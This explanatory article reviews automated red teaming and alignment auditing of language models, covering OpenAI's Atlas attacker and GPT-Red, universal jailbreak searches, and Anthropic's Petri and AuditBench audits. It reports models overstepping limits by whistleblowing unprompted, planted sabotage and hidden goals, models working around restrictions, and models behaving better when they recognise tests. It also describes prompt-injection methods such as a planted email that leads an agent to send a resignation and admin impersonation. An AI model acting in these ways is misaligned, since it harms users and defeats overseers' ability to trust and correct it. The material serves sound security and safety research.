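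In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that the company had built to find such weaknesses first. The attacker is a language model, and it works in a loop:

1. It proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection.
3. The attacker receives a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
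4. It revises the injection and runs the simulation again, as often as needed.
5. It commits to a final version, which counts as its attempt.

Within a single attempt, the attacker uses the traces to improve its injection. Reinforcement learning over many attempts also updates the attacker model, so it starts later attempts with better injections.

OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. First, it can handle rare and delayed rewards. Making an agent send money may take dozens of steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Second, OpenAI trains its most advanced models as attackers, so the attacker should improve whenever those models do. Third, the method can use large amounts of computing power and resembles how a persistent human attacker works, by trying things and repeating what succeeds.

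The traces also help with a problem Google's team faced, which is that a failed injection doesn't by itself show how close it came to working. Google's attackers relied on numerical estimates of how near the model was to taking the action the attacker wanted. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's reasoning and see where it began to treat the injection as suspicious.

According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated work had elicited a specific phrase or a single unwanted action. In the published example, the attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, treats its contents as instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing the reply.

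OpenAI also tells users that Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, such as sending an email. It does not explain why this check failed to stop the resignation. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* may help explain why: it found that Atlas sometimes asked before opening a link in a message and sometimes did not. Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but anyone with the browser could check this one.

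### From a finding to a fix

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. It also studies the traces for weaknesses outside the model, which may lead to changes in monitoring, the agent's safety instructions or the rest of the system. OpenAI can add attacks it observes in real use to the same process, so that its staff can imitate them and look for further weaknesses.

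One such discovery led to the December update, which gave all Atlas users a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. The Decoder reported that after the update, the agent recognised the resignation attack and asked the user what to do. This shows only that OpenAI had fixed an attack it already knew about. Google's old attacks also mostly failed against Gemini 2.5, but new ones did not. A harder test would let the attacker practise on the updated agent and measure how often it still succeeds.

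OpenAI did not publish the result of such a test, or any other success rate for the Atlas attacker. It didn't say how many injections the attacker tried, or how many worked before and after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. OpenAI's account therefore shows that the attacker can find serious weaknesses, but not how much safer the browser became.

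OpenAI also did not explain how it keeps the attacker's ideas varied, although its 2024 paper had shown how easily reinforcement learning narrows them. It reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, which is good evidence that the attacker adds something. It would be just as useful to know which attacks people found and the attacker missed.

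### How much the insider's advantage is worth

OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers through its access to its own models, its knowledge of its defences and its computing power. Its most distinctive advantage is access to the models' reasoning traces, which it does not show to users. Its automated attacker can use them to find out why an injection failed, while an outsider has to guess. The attacker can also practise in a simulator without being noticed and blocked, and OpenAI can send a fix to every user before outsiders discover the problem.

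Google's results give some reason for caution about OpenAI's advantage over outside attackers. The most successful attacker against Gemini 2.5 saw only the model's replies. The other two also used probabilities from the model, which outsiders can often only estimate, and they did worse. An attacker can therefore do very well without inside information, although access to full reasoning traces may still help OpenAI, since they contain much more information than probabilities. If a good attack costs less than $10, an attacker can also do well without much computing power, at least against an undefended model.

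There is also an imbalance that better tools can reduce but not remove. OpenAI has to find each weakness before outsiders do, while an outsider needs only one that OpenAI has missed. Suppose a browser agent has k weaknesses that outsiders would eventually discover, and OpenAI has a probability q of finding and fixing each one first. If these events are independent, the chance that OpenAI wins every race is

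q^k

If q is 90% and there are 20 weaknesses, the chance that OpenAI finds all of them first is about 12%. On average, OpenAI would find 18 of the 20 first, which would prevent a great deal of harm, but outsiders would still probably find at least one before OpenAI did.

Consistent with this, OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people, and says its goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that such attacks may never be fully mitigated and advised security staff to focus on limiting the risk and damage, Storyboard18 reported. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards.

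Some critics think automated red teaming addresses the wrong problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that it can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying difficulty in place, because these systems lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Zenity Labs argues that training against attacks covers only those someone has already seen. This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI's attacker also invents attacks and Google's training had some effect against new ones. Eriksen's objection is harder to answer, because training makes an agent less likely to obey a malicious email but does not remove its ability to do so.

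OpenAI partly acknowledges this in its advice to users, which recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts when a task doesn't need them and giving it narrow instructions instead of free rein over the inbox. Zenity Labs replies that many of the most useful tasks require access to accounts, and that people who see frequent requests for confirmation start to approve them without reading. Both points seem right, and a safeguard that depends on the user's constant attention will probably weaken as people come to trust the agent.

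By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limits outside the model. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. A filter on incoming text will often miss these messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter may lack the context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds, and whose employer also caps them because some customers will deceive the worker.

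For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for places where an attacker could both influence the agent and misuse one of its abilities. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. Unlike adversarial training, it can work even if the injection has completely fooled the model.

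But each of these limits covers only certain harms. Safe Url would probably not have stopped the resignation letter, which revealed no secret and went to the user's own CEO. An automated attacker is still useful for finding harmful actions that none of these limits cover. OpenAI continued to develop the method and announced a later attacker model, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

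## GPT-Red, an attacker model trained against OpenAI's own models

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI announced it on July 15, 2026, and had already used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model family it launched the same month. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. OpenAI's earlier attacker targeted the Atlas browser, whereas GPT-Red is supposed to work against any model in any harness.

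OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red starts from a weakness of ordinary adversarial training. Collections of attacks written by people or taken from real incidents are small, so a model soon learns their patterns but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Gemini 2.5 had this problem. OpenAI instead trains its models against an attacker that keeps changing.

GPT-Red writes both indirect and direct injections. In a direct injection, a user uses a message to try to override instructions from a product's developer. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot never to reveal a discount code, and a customer might try to talk the chatbot into revealing it.

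### How the self-play works

In self-play, an attacker model and defender models train together, so each side improves against the other. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The defenders were a varied group of models up to and including GPT-5.5.

OpenAI made most of the training scenarios out of tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or fixing code. Each scenario has its own threat model, which lets the attacker change one thing the defender will come across during the task, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. The attacker also has a set goal, such as stealing simulated private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter, but it can't change files that hold the user's standing instructions.

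Suppose a user has asked an agent to find a document, and GPT-Red controls one of the search results. Like the Atlas attacker, GPT-Red tests and revises its injection before committing to a final version. Software and model graders then check that the attack stays within the threat model. The agent encounters the injection partway through its task and continues from there.

GPT-Red earns a reward only if the attack is valid and reaches its goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and still finishes the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

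The validity check stops GPT-Red from winning by rewriting things that no real attacker could reach, and the requirement to finish the task stops a defender from getting a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

Attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, so Beutel and colleagues gave theirs a separate reward for variety. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red against varied opponents. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one early run against nine models, attacks that had beaten one model did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker was probably tailoring them. But the paper has no variety score like the one Beutel and colleagues used, and OpenAI judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse by reading them.

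### What search, computing power and environments each added

OpenAI attributes its results to scaling search, training and the range of scenarios. The most direct evidence is for search, which means letting the attacker try drafts on the target before committing to one. OpenAI gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the target and had it use them either as independent attempts or one after another, learning as it went. The sequential method succeeded at least once in a larger share of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

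The researchers compared training methods in smaller experiments that used only direct injections. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could search, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training the two together produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defenders learned to resist one approach, then rose when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly every version of the defender, so it seemed to remain able to exploit old weaknesses as it found new ones. When only the attacker trained, it became good mainly against the one defender it trained against.

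These experiments support self-play as a method, but they are weaker evidence for the effect of additional computing power. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and it calls GPT-Red's training the largest safety training run ever documented. It did not give the amount or compare versions of GPT-Red trained with more and less computing power.

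There is no separate test of how much the variety of training environments helped. A simple test would be to train one attacker on a few kinds of scenario and another on many, then compare them on unfamiliar kinds. GPT-Red did well in scenarios unlike those it had trained on, so the variety probably helped, but its performance could also be due to the skill of the model it started from.

### How GPT-Red compared with people

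OpenAI replicated a public contest in which people tried to plant indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in the contest's scenarios, which differed from the ones it had trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Both the contestants and GPT-Red could learn from failed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that contestants could see the agent's response and revise an attack before submitting it to the judges. GPT-Red could also query GPT-5.1 repeatedly, and its query tool can return a full record of the target's actions, the probabilities the target assigned to its words, and feedback from graders. GPT-Red therefore probably had better feedback than the contestants.

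It is harder to tell whether GPT-Red and the human attackers had equal numbers of attempts, because OpenAI does not report how many queries GPT-Red made per scenario or how many human attempts the 13% represents. GPT-5.1 was in only the second of the contest's two main waves and received the fewest attempts of any model. It ran without extended reasoning in the contest, and OpenAI does not say whether its replica did the same.

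The 13% does not match either of the contest's own measures. It is too high to be a success rate per attempt, since no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model. It is also too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, which was 35% even for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The technical paper offers a possible explanation. It calls the results average success rates and describes replacing the contest's human-written attacks with new ones, so the 13% may be the share of saved attacks that worked when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1. Many of the attacks in the contest's benchmark had originally beaten other models. If OpenAI used that benchmark, it compared attacks tailored to GPT-5.1 with attacks written mostly for other models.

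A comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as people. It did much better with the same query tool as GPT-Red, so some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from being able to query the target rather than from skill. But GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. People chose all the scenarios and goals in this test.

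### Attacks on working agents

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine.

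The result shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent. It is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, because an outsider would have had to build the simulation first. The test also covered only one target, and OpenAI does not report how many attempts on the live agent failed. GPT-Red changed the price by posing as a trusted administrator. Conventional software could prevent that by verifying the sender before allowing a price change, however convincing the message was. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it announced GPT-Red.

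In another test, GPT-Red tried to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. It could work through the scenarios in any order and apply what it learned in one to the next. GPT-5.5 attempted the same attacks with the same harness, and each attacker ran three times. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Because both attackers had the same access, this test is better evidence than the contest that GPT-Red's training helped. However, it covered only ten scenarios, and a small model is probably an easier target than Sol.

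### What changed in GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections and added them to GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's opponents in self-play. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

OpenAI reports that Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections as its best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. This ratio is hard to interpret without the actual failure rates. A drop from 60% to 10% and a drop from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but the first would leave a model that is still easy to attack.

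The results are clearer for a class of direct injections called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which an early version of GPT-Red found. According to the announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. The technical paper gives the rates as 94.8% and 4.1%.

OpenAI describes the attack class as novel, but contest participants found a similar one. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and one with the same name had the highest success rate, 4.3%. OpenAI does not say when GPT-Red found the class, so its discovery may have come first. Even so, the overlap shows that GPT-Red can find attacks that skilled people also find, and is weaker evidence that it can find attacks they miss.

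Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

A company whose chatbot received 1,000 such attempts a day from attackers as good as GPT-Red would expect one to succeed about every two days. Most real attempts are likely to be cruder, and OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards in its products.

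Indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones, and they matter more for agents that read email and web pages. OpenAI added a section on GPT-Red to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on August 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the success rates as 3.77% for Sol (about 75 times its rate for direct injections), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Under the same formula, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of success against Sol within ten attempts and 98% within 100.

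The 3.77% is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because the system card divides successes by the total number of queries to the target, while OpenAI's announcement gives the 84% as a share of scenarios. At 3.77% per attempt, an attacker with 48 independent attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in about 84% of them. The real share for Sol would probably be lower, because some scenarios are much harder than others. OpenAI reports steady improvement since GPT-5.3 on a consistent measure, so the progress is real, but its size is unclear.

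The table below puts these results alongside OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6. The rates for GPT-5.1 come from the same tests.

| Attacks | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol | Share that succeeded against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | not given |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in scenarios like the contest's | 3.77% | not given |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" direct injections | 4.1% | 94.8% |
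| Known injections through connected apps such as email | 0% | 35.1% |
| Known injections through search and developers' own tools | 9.0% | 57.7% |
| Human-written attacks from the contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error | not given |
| Strong attacks and types of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% | not given |

The last row deserves more attention than the announcement gave it. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left some collections of tasks out of training, including all those in which an agent writes code. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. The tests are deliberately hard, and OpenAI notes that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. The failures still matter, because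 a real attacker would also choose the strongest attacks available.

### Whether the resistance extends beyond GPT-Red

A model trained on one attacker's output should learn to resist that attacker. OpenAI infers more broadly that GPT-5.6 is now harder for anyone to attack with prompt injections.

Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-5.6 resisted the contest's human-written attacks and did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an outside benchmark of direct injections. GPT-Red could also query GPT-5.6 and revise its indirect injections before submitting them, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks.

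However, the contest's attacks were written for models from 2025, and Google found that a new model can resist old attacks without resisting new ones. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the test, but it had practised on GPT-5.5 and its predecessors, so its results may still understate what an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI could check this by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the measurements. That might reveal new weaknesses, because OpenAI reports that further self-play has found new threats that can break existing models, although more training has also improved resistance to them.

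It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Greater general ability could have helped the model recognise injections, or it could have made the model more likely to follow them, as Shi and colleagues suspected had happened with Gemini. Sol did slightly worse than the smaller Terra and Luna against GPT-Red's indirect injections, but better than Luna against known attacks through search and developers' tools.

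Outside tests would help settle the matter, but those in the system card covered jailbreaks, not prompt injection. The evidence on later models doesn't fill this gap either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on versions of Sol and Luna introduced in ChatGPT in August, gives Sol a perfect score against known injections in connected apps, but its robustness tests do not include GPT-Red. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim does not address prompt injection and is again the company's own assessment.

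OpenAI hopes the process will sustain itself, with more robust models giving the next attacker better practice and stronger attackers producing better training data for the next model. Low success rates could hinder this. At 0.05%, GPT-Red succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. Feedback on partial progress might make up for this, and indirect injections, at 3.77%, provide much more to learn from. If GPT-Red never considers a kind of attack, it won't get better at it, and the models trained on its output won't get better at resisting it.

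### Gaps in coverage and the risk of over-refusal

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks that seek content OpenAI's policies forbid. The first two matter for products such as Atlas, whose agent looks at screenshots of web pages and may work with a user for a long time. GPT-Red can already make images that contain prompt injections, but the published success rates don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists them.

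The jailbreak results suggest that training against injections does not automatically help against other attacks. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The company calls these results provisional because it is still changing the test. The test also leaves out the classifiers that check conversations in OpenAI's products and make jailbreaks much harder.

A model can also become more robust by refusing too much. OpenAI says it tested for this and found that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. The self-play design makes this plausible, because defenders had to finish their tasks to earn a reward. But neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives figures for over-refusal.

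The most useful figures would come from tasks in which an agent should follow instructions in a document, such as when a user asks it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email. An agent that had learned to distrust every instruction in an email would resist injections but fail at this task. The system card reports that Sol refuses fewer harmless biology questions than GPT-5.5, but refusing a harmless question is a different mistake from ignoring instructions that the user wants followed.

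### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It considers these especially dangerous in cybersecurity, where a serious attack may take dozens or hundreds of steps and needing a new jailbreak for every step would slow the attacker down.

The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 1,000 chips running for 29 days. OpenAI combined several methods, including reinforcement learning, and tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure how many an attacker could complete with Sol's help.

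| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking turned off | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities, whereas some jailbreaks get past a refusal but make the model's answers too poor to be useful. Even before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, they stopped most of the attempts. The 0% applies only to this jailbreak and doesn't measure how many others remain.

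Outside testers soon found more weaknesses. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for over a month from June 3, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the system in several rounds while OpenAI made fixes. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

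The institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and learn immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. Real attackers lack this help, so the institute's speed isn't a reliable guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need. But OpenAI's own automated search presumably had at least as much access, and after 700,000 GPU hours it had still missed jailbreaks that a few specialists could find. This is a good reason to keep paying for outside testers even when a company can easily afford automated search.

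### The danger of the attacker model itself

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so criminals don't get a specialised attacker. It also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so those models can learn from the attacks without learning to write them.

This caution seems justified, because GPT-Red could also be used against other companies' products. In the contest, attacks that had worked on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 also succeeded more than 10% of the time on nearly every other model, although Claude Opus 4.5 resisted almost all of them. An attacker that can also practise on each target would probably do better. Simple injections are already easy to produce, so a stolen copy of GPT-Red would be most useful against well-defended agents.

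Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September GPT-Red found injections that spread somewhat like a computer worm. In simulations, agents that read one of them copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could come across it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. Researchers had already described AI worms in 2024, but an automated attacker that can find such injections could be used to release a worm as well as to prepare for one.

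OpenAI plans to train future models against self-replicating injections. Outside commentators told companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages, because an agent that can't do either can't pass an injection on.

GPT-Red's own behavior is also uncertain, because it is a capable model that has been rewarded for deceiving other models and can write and run code. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into its training, partly to preserve its honesty and willingness to follow instructions. The technical paper does not report whether this worked.

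Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, other developers can't use it to check their own agents, and outsiders can't verify its success rates. OpenAI could give trusted testers supervised access without letting them copy the model, much as it let the UK AI Security Institute examine its safeguards. The testers could then run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and compare it with attackers that weren't used in GPT-5.6's training.

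## Anthropic's auditing agents

GPT-Red always has a set goal, and a grader can check whether it reached that goal. Anthropic builds agents for a more open-ended job, which it calls an alignment audit. These agents look for unwanted behaviour in a model, such as deceiving users, flattering them or pursuing a hidden aim. They also check whether the model would help an outsider do harm.

An auditing agent, which may have no specific goal, has to think of situations in which a model might misbehave, create them, and decide whether what happened was a problem. An attack has plainly worked if an assistant emails a passport number to a stranger, but if the assistant praises a mediocre business plan, someone has to decide whether that was politeness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Finding no problems is also ambiguous, because the auditor may have tested the wrong situations.

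To measure how much auditors miss, researchers plant flaws in models. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three of the teams found it. But people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors. An agent can repeat the audit with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can run it often enough to calculate a success rate.

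### The three agents of 2025

Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The first, the investigator, can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn some of a model's internal activity into a form people can read. When Anthropic tested the investigator on the model that the human teams had investigated, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings.

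Pooling runs helps an auditor less than repeated attempts help an attacker. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one run in ten would succeed about 75% of the time. But an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, while an auditor with ten theories still has to pick the right one. The 42% pooled success rate may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

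The second agent designs and runs tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, then analyses the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Its task was much easier than the investigator's because the researcher had told it what to look for.

The third agent is the closest to a red team. Anthropic built it for the audit of Claude 4, and it holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The agent produces many transcripts that might be concerning, and a person has to review them. In the Claude 4 audit, it found behaviour that nobody had planted, including what Anthropic called a "spiritual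 bliss" state, in which conversations drifted towards mystical themes.

### How Petri works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool for broad audits of this kind. An audit has three steps:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe in ordinary language a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. For each seed, an auditor model plans a scenario and plays everyone and everything around the target. It writes messages from simulated users, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.
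3. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours, so people can read the most worrying ones first.

The auditor makes up what the tools return, so a researcher can place a model inside a fictional company without building the company's email system. Anthropic says testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

In the first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Several models, without being asked, tried to report wrongdoing at their fictional employers to outsiders. They did so more often when their instructions gave them wide autonomy, and less often when the company's leaders weren't complicit. Some tried to report acts the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

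A judge model can count how often whistleblowing happens, but people have to decide whether it is a flaw, because that is a question of values. Anthropic thinks whistleblowing could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current models, which often have only part of the relevant information and misread what they have. The candy case is easier to judge, because Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

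Petri's scores also differ from attack success rates. Each score is an average over scenarios that researchers chose, so adding scenarios that invite deception could raise every model's deception score. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios but don't estimate how often a model deceives real users.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 seeds, along with measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Version 3.0, released in May, separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify either one. It also works with Bloom, a tool for studying a single behaviour in depth. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom turns a written description of a behaviour into scenarios and a scoring guide.

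Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Neutrality was a reasonable concern, since the first demonstration had rated Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 on overall misaligned behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

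### Audits in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it runs a larger audit of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It describes about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A judge scored each investigation on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

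In the main runs, the auditor could connect the target to real tools on isolated computers instead of making up the tools' output. Some sessions included copies of Anthropic's code or started from records of real work done there. The isolation matters because Claude models have acted on real websites during other evaluations.

Mythos 5.1 did better overall on this audit than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic in July had called its most aligned model to date on the same audit. An overall score alone would not show that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to believe people who claimed, without proof, to have permission for something harmful, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

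Anthropic lists several blind spots. Most of the investigations are in English, and few cover very long tasks. The auditor also plays any other agents in a scenario, and may not behave as a real group of agents would.

Some behaviour is also too rare to find this way. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If a behaviour appeared in one investigation in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 investigations would have about a 34% chance of including it at least once. Auditors can improve the odds by concentrating on risky situations, but Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

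The auditors and the judge were also Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, as a grader, scored bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, but only by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A weakness that the auditor, judge and target all share would be harder to measure.

### What planted flaws can show

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit, including the person who reads the results, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average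 scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had found the evidence against the other two. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this information when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report and a set of averages. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 3. The average rises by less than 0.06, but anyone who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts will see the problem.

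The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on the agent's scores alone. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would be strong evidence.

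Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones because of how researchers plant them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a tendency to oppose AI regulation. They planted some behaviours with example conversations and others with synthetic documents about the behaviour, then trained every model not to confess. Their investigating agent found the behaviours planted with documents much more easily. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

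If the method of planting matters this much, a success rate on planted flaws is a poor guide to the rate on natural flaws, which arise by accident during ordinary training. It could be too low, since AuditBench's models had learned to conceal their behaviour and a natural flaw may be unconcealed. It could also be too high. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of the techniques that made their saboteurs state their intentions worked only because of how they had trained them. Nobody can measure the success rate on natural flaws directly, because that would require a complete list of them.

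Anthropic has acknowledged since 2025 that planted flaws may be unrepresentative. It still uses them because they are the only cases in which researchers know the right answer, and it has made the flaws harder to find. With ordinary chat tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had another model generate varied prompts, raised this to more than 50%. The scoring was lenient in both cases, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

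AuditBench also found that some tools reliably revealed evidence of the hidden behaviour when researchers ran them separately, but did little to improve the agent's success rate. The agent often used a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as incidental.

### Models that recognise tests

A simulated scenario can fail even if the auditor does everything right, because the target may recognise it as a test and behave better than it would in real use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, cites some direct evidence of this from that model's system card. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly in the automated audit, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. The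 effect on other evaluations was limited.

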